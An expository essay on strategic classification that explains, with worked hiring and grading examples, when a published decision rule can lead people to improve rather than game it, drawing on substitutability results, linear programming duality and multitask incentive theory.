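# Can a classifier alone make people improve when gaming it is cheaper?

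## Gaming, improvement and the published classifier

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects know the rule and can change the data it uses. A classifier, in this setting, is any rule that turns measurements of a person or firm into a decision such as "accept" or "reject". Lenders, universities and employers use such rules, and applicants have good reason to look for ways to raise their scores. They can improve, by becoming better borrowers, students or employees, or they can game the rule by changing only the measurements, which is often the easier way to pass. The question is whether the choice of rule can, by itself, lead people to improve when gaming would be easier.

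Suppose an employer hires programmers by a written test. The employer is the *designer*, who chooses and publishes the rule, and each applicant is an *agent*. The employer cares about the applicant's programming skill, the *attribute*, but can see only the test score, a *feature*. An applicant who learns to program raises the score by raising the attribute, which is called *improvement*. Memorising answers raises the score without making the applicant more skilled, which is called *gaming*. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) uses nearly the same example, a candidate who prepares for an interview either by learning the material or by memorising answers from the internet. Learning should take more effort than memorising, as *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (Chen, Wang and Liu, 2020) argues about coding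 skills and memorised solutions.

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a review of the field by Podimata (2025), sets out the standard account. The designer first announces a rule without knowing the agents' true starting points. Each agent, who knows the rule and their own starting point, then decides whether to change their features and by how much. The designer applies the rule to the resulting features. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side publicly commits to a move and the other reacts. The agent's *best response* is the action with the highest benefit net of cost, and the agent can always do nothing at zero cost. In a *one-shot setting*, each agent faces the rule once, and nothing they learn or fake carries over to a later test.

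### The first model: every response is gaming

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its standard form. Its opening example is school admission. The number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so on past data it predicts success well. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who know that the number counts can buy an attic full of unread ones.

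This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that this happens to classifiers because gaming is usually much cheaper than improvement, so people game more often and the classifier becomes less accurate.

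Worry about gaming is a common reason for keeping credit-scoring rules secret. Hardt and colleagues do not consider secrecy a robust remedy, because information leaks, outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, and regulators sometimes require disclosure. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

In the 2016 model, the designer is called "Jury" and the agent "Contestant". A true classifier h gives the correct decision for every original input x. Jury publishes a classifier f, Contestant moves from x to a new input x′ at a cost, and Jury succeeds when f(x′) = h(x). Contestant cannot change the correct decision, because it depends only on the original input. The model therefore treats a child who reads all the new books the same as one whose parents leave them in the attic. It codes acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so going from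 rejection to acceptance is worth 2, and Contestant moves only if the lowest cost of reaching an accepted input is less than 2.

The assumption suits problems such as spam filtering, because a spammer who rewrites a message to get past a filter is still a spammer. Hardt and colleagues tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The assumption suits hiring, lending and education much less well. Kleinberg and Raghavan objected that some effort is self-improvement, and they cite the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven types of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes tests want teachers to do three of these, namely work more effectively, teach more and work harder. The other four are reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating, so gaming in this literature includes much that breaks no rule.

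Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, formally define a response as improvement if it causes a positive change in the true outcome, and as gaming if it changes only the prediction. Their example is a software company that counts applicants' open-source contributions. Extra contributions are improvement if contributing builds skill, but gaming if skilled people simply contribute more and learn nothing by it. A correlation between contributions and skill fits either case, so it can't show whether contributing causes skill. Miller and colleagues also point out that "gaming" tends to carry a moral judgement, usually from the standpoint of whoever runs the system.

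The change of view alters what it means for a classifier to make a mistake. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, write down both versions. Let x′ be the agent's features after the best response to f, and let y(x) be the true label of someone with features x. Then

- if responses are cosmetic, the error is the probability that f(x′) ≠ y(x);
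- if responses can change the outcome, the error is the probability that f(x′) ≠ y(x′).

They show that, with a single feature, the threshold that minimises the second error is at least as high as the best threshold for people who do not respond, and no higher than the best threshold for people whose responses are purely cosmetic. They assume that someone who changes their features becomes as likely to qualify as people who had the new features from the start. Memorised answers violate that assumption, so modelling them requires tracking the attribute separately.

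### A test one point out of reach

Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, do this in the simplest possible way. Let x be the applicant's skill, a⁺ the amount of improvement and a⁻ the amount of gaming, all in points. Skill after the response is x + a⁺. The test score is

z = x + a⁺ + a⁻.

The employer sees z but not its parts. Suppose that improvement costs c⁺ = 1.5 per point, gaming costs c⁻ = 0.4 per point, and passing is worth 2. An applicant who is 1 point short of the pass mark gains 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by learning the missing point and 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 by memorising it. Both are better than failing, which is worth 0, and memorising is the best response. Mixing the two does not help, because each tenth of a point learned instead of memorised adds 0.11 to the cost and nothing to the score. The applicant also has no reason to aim above the pass mark, since extra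 points add to the cost and bring no benefit.

Moving the pass mark would not make learning a better choice than memorising. An applicant who is d points short nets 2 − 1.5d by learning and 2 − 0.4d by memorising, so memorising is ahead by 1.1d at any distance from the mark.

| Points short of the pass mark | Net gain from learning | Net gain from memorising | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8 | Memorise |
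| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | Memorise |
| 3 | −2.5 | 0.8 | Memorise |
| 6 | −7 | −0.4 | Do nothing |

The pass mark does change who responds. Memorising is worthwhile for anyone less than 2/0.4 = 5 points short. With a pass mark of 10, applicants with skill between 5 and 10 memorise and learn nothing; with a pass mark of 12, those between 7 and 12 do the same. Shrivastava and colleagues show that linear rules in general produce a band that moves with the pass mark, and its width is the value of passing times the best available ratio of weight to cost. The arithmetic in this example assumes that a point of effort is guaranteed to add a point to the score, whether applicants learn or memorise. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows that the pass mark can affect which action people choose if improvement tends to raise the score by more than gaming does and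 chance plays a part.

Moving the pass mark can still make the employer's decisions accurate. Suppose the job requires a skill of 10 and the employer sets the mark at 15. An applicant with a skill of 10.5 gains the missing 4.5 points by memorising, at a cost of 1.8, and passes. For an applicant with a skill of 9.5, the cost would be 2.2, so they stay out. The employer hires the right people, but every applicant is only as skilled as before, and most of those who passed did memorising that is of no use to anybody. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022), in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, note that the shifted rule in their linear model classifies perfectly but may still be a poor choice, because it wastes the chance to encourage people to improve.

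Designers can benefit when people improve. For example, a bank can make more good loans if its applicants take a money-management course. Jin and colleagues argue that even a selfish designer who values only accurate decisions has a reason to prefer improvement, since the person who improves deserves the better decision. Kleinberg and Raghavan reject the goal of eliminating gaming altogether. A rule that no one's behaviour can affect would achieve it, but would also give no one a reason to make the kinds of effort that the designer values.

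### One feature or two

So far, learning and memorising have raised the same score. Much of the literature studies a different situation, in which gaming changes one feature and improvement changes another, and results from the two situations are easy to confuse. Chen and colleagues sort features into improvable (such as education), manipulable (such as social media presence) and immutable (such as age). Ahmadi and colleagues label each feature as a direction of improvement or of gaming.

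When a classifier scores separate features, the designer can weight them to favour improvement over gaming. Suppose an employer adds up a test score and a score for keywords on the applicant's CV. Suppose also, for this case only, that applicants can raise the test score by learning but not by memorising. Learning takes 1.5 units of effort per point, and padding the CV takes 0.4. With equal weights, padding is the easier way to pass. If the employer cuts the weight on the CV to 0.2, an applicant needs five points of padding to add one point to the total, which takes 2 units of effort, while learning still takes 1.5. If passing is worth 2 units, someone 1 point short now gains 0.5 by learning and nothing by padding. Learning is the easier way to pass whenever the CV weight is below 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27, of the weight on the test.

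Giving a manipulable feature little or no weight may discard real information. The number of books at home, for example, did predict success at school. Whether a low weight is enough to prevent manipulation can depend on how the costs of changing different features combine. Chen and colleagues prove that if a manipulable feature has any weight at all, almost everyone who responds will manipulate it somewhat, so only dropping the feature rules manipulation out. Their cost function treats a combined change rather like a straight-line distance, so a small change in a second feature adds almost nothing to the cost of a large change in the first. With a constant cost per point, as in the CV example, the agent puts everything into the route with the lowest cost, and a low weight is enough to prevent manipulation.

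None of this works when learning and memorising change the same feature. If the test score has weight w, a unit of effort adds w/1.5 points to the total through learning and w/0.4 through memorising. Memorising therefore adds 3.75 times as much for any positive w. Setting w to zero stops the memorising but also removes the reason to learn.

Designers don't always need to limit a classifier to features that cause the true outcome. A test score, for example, is an effect of skill. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which a rule that uses only such an effect still produces improvement, because the effort involved in each change makes it worthwhile to change the cause too. The problem with the job test is that improving skill takes more effort than gaming the test.

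Some situations lie in between, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example of a review platform that ranks restaurants by the quality of their reviews and their number of visitors. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food and service raise both numbers. The platform may therefore be able to favour improvement by balancing the weights it gives the two numbers, even if each trick is the cheapest way to raise the number it targets. How far this can go depends on how the cost of the best mixture of tricks compares with the cost of improving, a comparison that a general impossibility theorem makes exact.

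### What counts as part of the classifier

*Classifier design* means choosing the weights, the thresholds and, if there are several tests, their order. An *external instrument* is anything else the designer adds to change incentives, such as a subsidy for training, an audit of how applicants got their scores, or *recourse*, which is advice telling rejected applicants what changes would reverse the decision. Using this distinction, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) write in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* that when improvement costs more than gaming in a one-shot setting, no one can get the agent to choose improvement without external instruments such as recourse or subsidies. Using a sequence of tests still counts as classifier design, but the setting is no longer one-shot.

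In the job example, changing the weights or pass marks doesn't change the cost of training (1.5) or the cost of gaming (0.4). A training subsidy lowers the first, and an audit with penalties in effect raises the second. Some ordinary remedies that look like changes to the test also change costs. For example, an employer who writes new questions for every sitting raises the cost of memorising, perhaps above the cost of learning. In these models, costs are fixed before the designer chooses a rule, so new questions count as an external instrument.

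## When a single published rule can make improvement the best choice

Since the designer in these models cannot change what an action costs, the only thing left to adjust is how many points the action earns. Suppose an employer observes several features and adds them up, giving feature i a weight of wᵢ. Let P be a table of effects with a row for each feature and a column for each action, so that the entry in row i and column j is the amount by which one unit of action j raises feature i. One unit of action j then adds (Pᵀw)ⱼ to the score, which is the sum of its effects on all the features, each multiplied by the feature's weight. If a unit of the action costs cⱼ, an agent who chooses it gets

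(Pᵀw)ⱼ / cⱼ

points for each unit of cost. Jin and colleagues call this the return on investment.

They prove that when every unit of an action costs the same, an agent who responds to a pass mark puts all their effort into the action with the highest return. An agent who reached the pass mark partly through an action with a lower return could replace it with enough of the highest-return action to make up the lost points, and still pass at a lower total cost. In the job test, the highest-return action is always memorising. If two actions tie, Jin and colleagues assume that the agent follows the designer's recommendation or, without one, picks the action that improves the attribute most. Below, a rule "induces" an action if that action is a best response, even if it ties with another.

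Shrivastava and colleagues prove the same result for actions that each change one feature. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) extends it to features that affect one another. Diet affects cholesterol, for example, so a rule that rewards low cholesterol also rewards eating better. It also rewards taking cholesterol-lowering drugs, which a doctor may consider less desirable. People still change only one feature directly, the one with the highest ratio of total effect to cost, where the total effect is the sum over every causal path. If some desirable feature has a higher ratio than every undesirable one, people put all their effort into a desirable feature.

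The designer can use this to check an existing rule, but it doesn't establish whether any weights would pass.

### Substitutability

The answer depends on how cheaply an agent can replace an improvement action with other actions. Let pᵢ be the column of P for action i, which lists its effect on every feature. The *substitutability* of action i is

κᵢ = min cᵀa / cᵢ, over all a ≥ 0 with Pa ≥ pᵢ.

Here the vector a lists the amount of each action in a combination, cᵀa is the combination's cost, and Pa is its effect on the features. So κᵢ is the lowest cost of a combination that matches or exceeds the effect of action i on every feature, divided by the cost of action i. It is at most 1 because action i alone is one such combination.

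In the job test, 0.4 units of effort spent on memorising raise the score as much as 1.5 units spent on learning, so κ for learning is 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27. In the earlier case with a test score and CV keywords, no amount of padding on the CV raises the test score. Nothing can replace learning there, so its κ is 1, even though padding takes less effort per point.

Jin and colleagues prove that these numbers settle the matter for rules with a pass mark:

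- If κ = 1 for an action, some weights w induce it, and an algorithm can find them in polynomial time (that is, without the running time exploding as the number of actions and features grows).
- If κ < 1 for every improvement action, no rule induces improvement.

The word "every" matters in the second statement, since an improvement action may have κ below 1 only because a better improvement action can replace it. For example, a student may learn more per hour from a good textbook than from a bad one, and the designer has no reason to mind if the student switches. But the lowest-effort replacement for an action never includes an action that could itself be replaced with less effort. So if every improvement action has κ below 1, the lowest-effort replacement for each of them consists entirely of gaming.

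In that case, a designer who wants accurate decisions should use the weights that best predict quality when nobody responds. Jin and colleagues show that a pass mark people reach by gaming accepts the same people as some lower mark would if they did nothing. The designer therefore only needs to raise the mark, as the employer did in the earlier example.

### Why more complicated rules do not help

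The concept of substitutability comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan, whose model allows a much wider range of rules. Their agent has a fixed budget of effort and uses it to get the highest score it can, like a student who wants the best grade and not just a pass. They note that a budget and a cost per unit of effort are in a sense equivalent. Features may have diminishing returns, so the tenth hour of study may add less to a test mark than the first.

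The designer may choose any *monotone* rule, meaning that raising a feature never lowers the score and there is always at least one feature whose increase would raise it. A weighted sum is monotone if no weight is negative and at least one is positive. It remains monotone if the designer adds a bonus for doing well in two subjects at once.

An *effort profile* lists how much effort the agent puts into each action. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any monotone rule (one where raising a feature never lowers the score) makes a given profile a best response, some linear rule (a weighted sum) does too. Their polynomial-time algorithm finds either suitable weights or a combination of actions that takes less effort and scores at least as well under every monotone rule. If no weights work, adding bonuses or using an elaborate statistical model won't help either, as long as the rule stays monotone.

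They also prove that whether a rule can induce a profile depends only on which actions the profile includes, not on the amount of each. If some rule gets a student to spend nine hours on reading and one on exercises, another rule gets the same student to spend five hours on each.

A rule with a pass mark is not monotone in this sense, because extra points stop counting once the agent has passed. Kleinberg and Raghavan left open which kinds of rule suit such yes-or-no decisions. If the agent bears a cost per unit of effort, however, the impossibility carries over easily. A combination that takes less effort and matches or exceeds the original action on every feature will pass whenever the original action would have, so the agent prefers it.

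### Converting effort and finding weights

The proof that a low κ rules out an action shows that the agent could do better by moving effort to other actions. Suppose κ is 0.8 and an agent puts 10 units of effort into the action. Some combination of other actions achieves at least as much on every feature with 8 units. Under any monotone rule, switching to that combination does not lower the agent's score, and the agent can use the remaining 2 units to raise it, so the original plan was not the best one.

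It is less obvious that κ = 1 is enough for suitable weights to exist. The proof uses linear programming, the study of how to maximise or minimise a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Treat each weight as a price that the designer pays for a point of that feature, and require that no action earns more than it costs. The designer then looks for the prices at which a unit of action j earns as much as possible:

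maximise (Pᵀw)ⱼ, subject to (Pᵀw)ₖ ≤ cₖ for every action k and w ≥ 0.

Every linear program has a dual, and when a program has an optimal solution, its dual has one with the same value. The dual of this program is to find the lowest-cost combination of actions that matches or exceeds action j on every feature. This is the agent's problem of replacing action j, and the minimum cost is κⱼcⱼ. So if κⱼ = 1, there are feature weights for which the weighted sum of action j's effects equals its cost, while no other action's weighted sum exceeds that action's cost. With these weights, no action has a higher return than action j.

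The same calculation shows that when κ is below 1, even the best possible weights give an action only κ times the highest return available. For learning in the job test, that is 0.27 times the return on memorising.

With diminishing returns, the designer divides each price by the rate at which that feature rises with effort at the target profile. If the homework mark rises half as fast as the test mark there, its weight must be twice what it would be if both rose equally fast. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that the agent's budget and the shape of the returns affect the weights but not whether suitable weights exist. A designer can therefore learn that some rule would induce a form of effort before knowing enough to write that rule.

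The argument resembles an earlier one in contract theory, which studies how to pay people whose effort the payer cannot see. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) presents a 1991 result by the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz. Payments based on outcomes can induce an action unless some mixture of other actions produces the same probability of each outcome at a lower average cost to the worker. The proof also uses linear programming duality. Kleinberg and Raghavan acknowledge the resemblance, but note that in the standard contract model the worker takes one action and chance determines one outcome. In their model, the agent divides effort among several activities, and different divisions can produce the same features.

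Another difference is that Hermalin and Katz's condition involves exactly the same outcomes, whereas κ involves features that are at least as high. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) traces this difference to which contracts are allowed. It gives the first kind of condition for arbitrary contracts and the second for contracts that never pay less for a better outcome. No contract of the latter kind can make an action the best choice if some cheaper mixture of actions produces outcomes that are at least as good.

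Rules that sometimes penalize higher features can therefore, in theory, induce improvement where monotone rules can't. Suppose a unit of study raises a test mark and a homework mark by 1 each, while a unit of some trick raises the test mark by 3 and the homework mark by 2. No monotone rule can induce study. A rule that gives credit only when both marks rise by the same amount would induce it, because the trick always raises the test mark by more than the homework mark. But a student could defeat this rule by using the trick and then deliberately answering a few test questions wrong.

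### Homework and a test

Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate their condition with a teacher who grades a course on a test and homework. Suppose a unit of effort spent studying raises both marks by 1. The same effort raises only the test mark, by a, if spent cheating on the test, and only the homework mark, by b, if spent copying answers from the internet.

A student can replace one unit of study with 1/a units of cheating plus 1/b units of copying. If 1/a + 1/b is less than 1, this takes less effort than studying, so no monotone grading scheme can induce study. If the sum is at least 1, κ for studying is 1 and some choice of weights induces study.

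The weights are easy to find here. Let the test have weight w_T and the homework weight w_H. A unit of study adds w_T + w_H to the grade, a unit of cheating adds a·w_T, and a unit of copying adds b·w_H. When a and b are both above 1, studying does at least as well as either trick if

b − 1 ≤ w_T / w_H ≤ 1/(a − 1).

The lower limit curbs copying, and the upper limit curbs cheating. A value can satisfy both limits exactly when 1/a + 1/b is at least 1.

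| Test points from cheating (a) | Homework points from copying (b) | 1/a + 1/b | Test weight as a multiple of homework weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 to 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Exactly 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | None |

When a = b = 1.5 and both weights are 1, a student gains 2 points from a unit of study and 1.5 from a unit of either trick. The proportions are the same in a case that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe as somewhat surprising, in which each trick adds 3 points to its mark and studying adds 2 to both. When a = b = 2, studying and the two tricks earn the same number of points if the weights are equal, and one of the tricks earns the most if they are not.

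When a = b = 2.5, equal weights give 2 points for studying and 2.5 for cheating or copying. Lowering the test's weight makes cheating less attractive but copying more so. The student can replace a unit of study with 0.4 units of cheating and 0.4 of copying, which takes a fifth less effort.

When a = 3 and b = 1.2, whether the student studies depends on the weights. Equal weights give 2 points for studying and 3 for cheating, so the student cheats. If the teacher keeps the homework weight at 1 but cuts the test weight to 0.3, a unit of study adds 1.3 points, copying adds 1.2 and cheating adds 0.9, so the student studies. To make studying the best choice, the test should count for between a sixth and a third of the final grade.

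Dropping the test altogether would be a mistake, even though it is much easier to game than the homework. Homework would then decide the whole grade, and copying would beat studying by 1.2 points to 1. In the employer's case, by contrast, removing the manipulable CV keywords did prevent the manipulation. Studying has an advantage here because it raises both marks at once, and it loses that advantage if only one mark counts.

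### When cheaper gaming settles the matter

In all four cases in the table, gaming is the easier way to raise each mark on its own. A student who cared only about the test would cheat, and one who cared only about homework would copy. A grading scheme may still be able to induce study, because a student who games must put effort into two tricks to raise both marks, while studying raises both at once. The same applies to the restaurants on the review platform if each of their tricks raises only one number.

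With a single shared feature, as in the job test, there is no second trick to pay for, so the cheaper action always wins.

Huang and colleagues remark in their paper on sequential tests that their one-feature analysis also covers several features, because one can always project the features onto the score that determines the decision. This is true once someone has chosen the weights, but the choice of weights can determine which action takes less effort per point of score. In the classroom with a = b = 1.5 and equal weights of 1, a point of the grade takes 0.5 units of effort through studying and 0.67 through either trick. If the test has a weight of 3 and homework a weight of 1, a point takes 0.25 units through studying and 0.22 through cheating. A designer with several features therefore shouldn't assume from the start that gaming takes less effort per point.

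The condition also suggests that the employer with the job test could encourage learning by averaging the results of several tests. Suppose a point of skill raises every test score by 1, while each test has its own questions to memorise at a cost of 0.4 per point. An applicant can match a point of learning, which costs 1.5, by memorising a point on each test. This costs 1.2 with three tests and 1.6 with four. With four tests, an applicant whose average is 1 point below the pass mark gains 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by learning and 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 by memorising, so learning is the best response.

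Adding tests changes what the employer observes, so it goes beyond choosing weights. It also means fewer applicants respond, because learning is worthwhile only for those less than 2/1.5 = 1.33 points short, whereas memorising for the single test was worthwhile up to 5 points short. Adding tests fails if one trick works on all of them. If an applicant can pay a stand-in to take the tests for less than 1.5 per point of the average score, κ for learning falls below 1 again.

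### Choosing among several kinds of improvement

A designer may want agents to improve in more than one way. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a rule can confine effort to a list of desirable actions if and only if at least one of them has κ = 1. The rule may then have to direct all effort to that one action.

Their construction reverses the classroom example, so that the trick raises several features at once. Suppose a school grades physics and history. A unit of study in either subject raises that subject's mark by 3 points, and a unit of coaching in exam technique raises both marks by 2. Either kind of study has κ = 1, because gaining 3 points in one subject through coaching takes 1.5 units of effort instead of 1. But half a unit of each kind of study, one unit in total, adds 1.5 points to each mark, and 0.75 units of coaching does the same. The school can therefore induce physics study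 or history study, but no monotone rule induces a mixture of the two.

Physics study does at least as well as coaching only if physics has at least twice the weight of history, and history study does so only if history has at least twice the weight of physics. If the school gives the subjects equal weights, students choose coaching.

When there are more subjects and each coaching course covers a different pair of them, the school can induce study in a group of subjects together exactly when no two of them share a course. If each subject is drawn as a point and each course as a line between two points, such a group is what graph theory calls an independent set. Finding the largest independent set is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Finding a rule that induces as many desirable actions as possible is therefore NP-hard too.

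Kleinberg and Raghavan identify two cases where the designer can find the best profile efficiently. They assume the designer's objective is concave, which roughly means it doesn't favour extremes over a balance between them.

- If a rule can induce all the desirable actions together, it can also induce any division of effort among them. The designer picks the best division and then computes the weights.
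- If the list of desirable actions is short, the designer can go through every subset, check which ones a rule can induce, and find the best profile for each.

Ten desirable actions have 1,023 non-empty subsets, which a computer can check quickly, but fifty have about 10¹⁵. The hardness result concerns long lists with many overlapping tricks, so a teacher considering a handful of study activities doesn't need to worry about it.

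A designer may also want the best rule among those that induce only desirable actions, for example the one that best fits past data. If only one action is desirable, the suitable weights form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two suitable rules is also suitable, and standard optimisation methods work well. With several desirable actions, the set may not be convex. In the physics and history example, a rule that counts only physics is suitable, and so is one that counts only history, but their average leads to coaching. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe cases in which the suitable rules are exactly those that give weight to at most a fixed number of features. Finding the one that best fits the data is then NP-hard.

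Diminishing returns can cause the same problem even when the designer has already chosen which actions to induce. In another example by Kleinberg and Raghavan, two rules each lead the agent to divide a budget of 1 between the same two desirable actions. For the average of the two rules to do the same, the agent would have to spend 0.511 on one action and 0.566 on the other. That exceeds the budget, so the agent puts some effort into an undesirable action instead.

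Efthymiou and colleagues find a similar pattern for yes-or-no decisions. If the designer targets a single feature, the set of suitable classifiers is convex under a range of cost functions, including a constant cost per unit. With several target features, it is not convex in general. As a workaround, they suggest capping the total contribution of the undesirable features to the score, which limits the effort people put into those features but does not guarantee any particular amount of desirable effort.

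The form of the reward also affects how hard it is to find the best rule. Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, consider a designer who wants to raise the average quality of a population but sees only some of the features that matter. Every change people make to their features is real and takes effort in proportion to its size. If the reward grows with every point of the score, as when safer driving steadily lowers an insurance premium, the solution is simple. The designer gives each visible feature the same weight it has in true quality and leaves out the hidden ones.

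Only people close to a pass mark respond to it, so the designer has to consider where people start. In one example by Haghtalab and colleagues, quality depends equally on three features, and the designer sees only the second and third. Everyone starts at zero on the first two, while the third varies evenly across the population. Suppose it runs from −10 to 10 and nobody will move more than 1 unit. A rule that requires 1 unit of the second feature gets everyone to improve. A rule that weights the two visible features equally, as the simple solution would, gets only people near its boundary to improve and raises average quality by at most a twentieth as much. For pass marks in general, Haghtalab and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves at least a quarter of the best possible gain. It requires some noise in people's features and a separate tool for finding where people are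 most densely clustered.

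## What the impossibility result assumes about costs, people and chance

No rule makes learning the best response in the job test, because memorising raises the score just as much with less effort. That conclusion assumes that each extra point takes the same effort, that there is only one kind of applicant, and that effort always produces the expected number of points. Relaxing these assumptions can allow a rule to encourage improvement, though often less than it first seems.

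### When each point costs more than the last

Suppose leaked questions get harder to find as an applicant memorises more of them, and study gets more tiring the longer it goes on. Let aⱼ units of action j cost cⱼaⱼ². One point of learning still costs 1.5 and one point of memorising 0.4, but two points of learning now cost 6 and two points of memorising 1.6.

An applicant who is d points short looks for the cheapest way to pass:

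minimise Σ cⱼaⱼ², subject to Σ (Pᵀw)ⱼaⱼ = d.

A little more of action j costs 2cⱼaⱼ per unit and adds (Pᵀw)ⱼ points per unit. At the cheapest combination, an extra point must cost the same through every action in use, or the applicant could save by shifting effort from one to another. So 2cⱼaⱼ / (Pᵀw)ⱼ is the same for every action, which means that

aⱼ is proportional to (Pᵀw)ⱼ / cⱼ.

This ratio is the return on investment from the constant-cost case, where the action with the highest return got all the effort. With quadratic costs, every action gets effort in proportion to its return.

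In the job test, the ratios are 1/1.5 = 0.67 for learning and 1/0.4 = 2.5 for memorising, so learning supplies 0.67/3.17, or about 21%, of the points gained. Someone 1 point short still learns 0.21 points and memorises the other 0.79, because this costs 0.32 in total, compared with 0.4 for memorising the whole point.

The pass mark now affects how much people learn. An applicant with a skill of 9 learns 0.21 points if the mark is 10 and 0.42 if it is 11. The employer can increase learning only a limited amount by raising the mark, because responding is worthwhile only for applicants less than about 2.5 points short, and learning supplies 21% of the gain wherever the mark is.

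The 21% figure depends heavily on how fast costs rise. If aⱼ units cost cⱼ times a power of aⱼ, the share changes with that power as follows.

| Power | Cost of two points learned | Cost of two points memorised | Share of the gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant cost per point) | 3 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 7% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.6 | 21% |
| 3 | 12 | 3.2 | 34% |

With quadratic costs, learning's share of the gain stays below half as long as memorising costs less than learning, and it falls with every new way to game the test. If applicants discover a second trick that costs the same as memorising and gets harder independently of it, they use both, and learning supplies only 12% of the gain. With constant costs, a second trick at the same cost would make no difference.

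Rising costs can work against the designer too. With constant costs, a weight of 0.2 on CV keywords was enough to stop applicants padding their CVs. With quadratic costs, they still pad them a little, and learning accounts for 87% of the gain in the total score.

All of this requires each action to get harder separately. If applicants instead tire from their combined effort, so that the cost is the square of 1.5a⁺ + 0.4a⁻, memorising alone is again the lowest-cost way to pass. Kleinberg and Raghavan's impossibility theorem also still holds when the test score has diminishing returns, because these reduce the value of a learned point and a memorised point alike.

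A hard limit on gaming is an extreme case of rising costs. Suppose memorising and learning each have a constant cost per point, but only half a point's worth of questions has leaked. An applicant 1 point short can memorise half a point at a cost of 0.2 and learn the other half at a cost of 0.75. Passing is worth 2, which exceeds the total cost of 0.95, so the applicant does both, and half of the gain is real. Whether the impossibility result describes a particular test may therefore depend less on the cost of the first trick than on how soon applicants run out of tricks.

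Jin and colleagues say that their findings generalise to costs of this kind, but their appendix shows that they mean this narrowly. When the cost is the length of the effort vector, √(a₁² + a₂² + …), they derive effort proportional to Pᵀw. They note that a rule can then induce "partial improvement", and that their constant-cost theorems still apply when the rule induces pure gaming. But by their formula, an improvement action gets no effort only if (Pᵀw)ⱼ = 0, meaning the rule gives no weight to any feature the action raises. Their example of pure gaming is a set of exams in which each honest action has a dishonest counterpart with the same effects multiplied by some α above 1. By the formula, students would still put 1/(1 + α) of the effort on each pair into the honest action. So the impossibility theorem does not apply to the job test once costs rise in this way.

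### When a weaker incentive is better

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's classic economics paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) covers jobs in which several tasks compete for a worker's time. It shows that when an employer can measure one task well and another badly, the best incentive on the well-measured task may be weak, and a fixed wage may even be best. One of its examples is the debate about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

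For example, a teacher might spend t units of effort on drilling for the test and u units on teaching pupils to reason. She gets 1 unit of satisfaction from each unit of either, and her cost is (t² + u² + tu)/2, so doing more of one task makes the other harder. Without a bonus, she does 0.67 units of each. A bonus of 0.5 per unit of drilling raises t to 1.33 and lowers u to 0.33, and a bonus of 1 lowers u to 0. Each extra unit of drilling displaces half a unit of reasoning, so pupils are better off with no bonus if they gain more than twice as much from a unit of reasoning as from a unit of drilling.

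The result relies on the teacher doing some of the unmeasured work for its own sake. In the job test, applicants learn only to pass, so lowering the stakes gives them less reason to memorise but no more reason to learn. Lowering the stakes would help if some applicants enjoyed programming and memorising took up time they would otherwise spend on it. Haghtalab and colleagues also point out that, unlike their own model, the 1991 model has only one type of agent and has the employer pay for the rewards.

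### One rule for many kinds of people

The condition on κ applies to one set of costs and effects. If learning costs a few applicants only 0.3 per point, they will learn for the same test that others memorise. Finding a single rule that suits everybody is harder for the designer when people differ in what their effort achieves.

Alon, Dobson and colleagues (2020), in *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms*, study this problem with a grading example. Each student has one unit of effort. For a type A student, studying raises the test mark by 4 and the homework mark by p, while copying raises the homework mark by 9. For a type B student, studying raises the homework mark by 4 and the test mark by p, while cheating raises the test mark by 9. A teacher with only type A students can get them to study by counting just the test, and a teacher with only type B students can do so by counting just the homework.

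Now both types are in the same class. With weights w_T on the test and w_H on homework, type A studies if 4w_T + p·w_H ≥ 9w_H, and type B studies if 4w_H + p·w_T ≥ 9w_T. Adding the two conditions gives 4 + p ≥ 9, so a weighted sum can get both types to study only if p is at least 5. At p = 6, setting both weights to 1 gives 10 points for studying and 9 for cheating, so everyone studies.

At p = 4, no weighted sum works, but grading by the lower of the two marks does, because neither type of student can raise the lower mark by cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan found that a weighted sum can do anything a more complicated monotone rule can do. This example shows that their finding, which holds for one type of student, does not extend to two.

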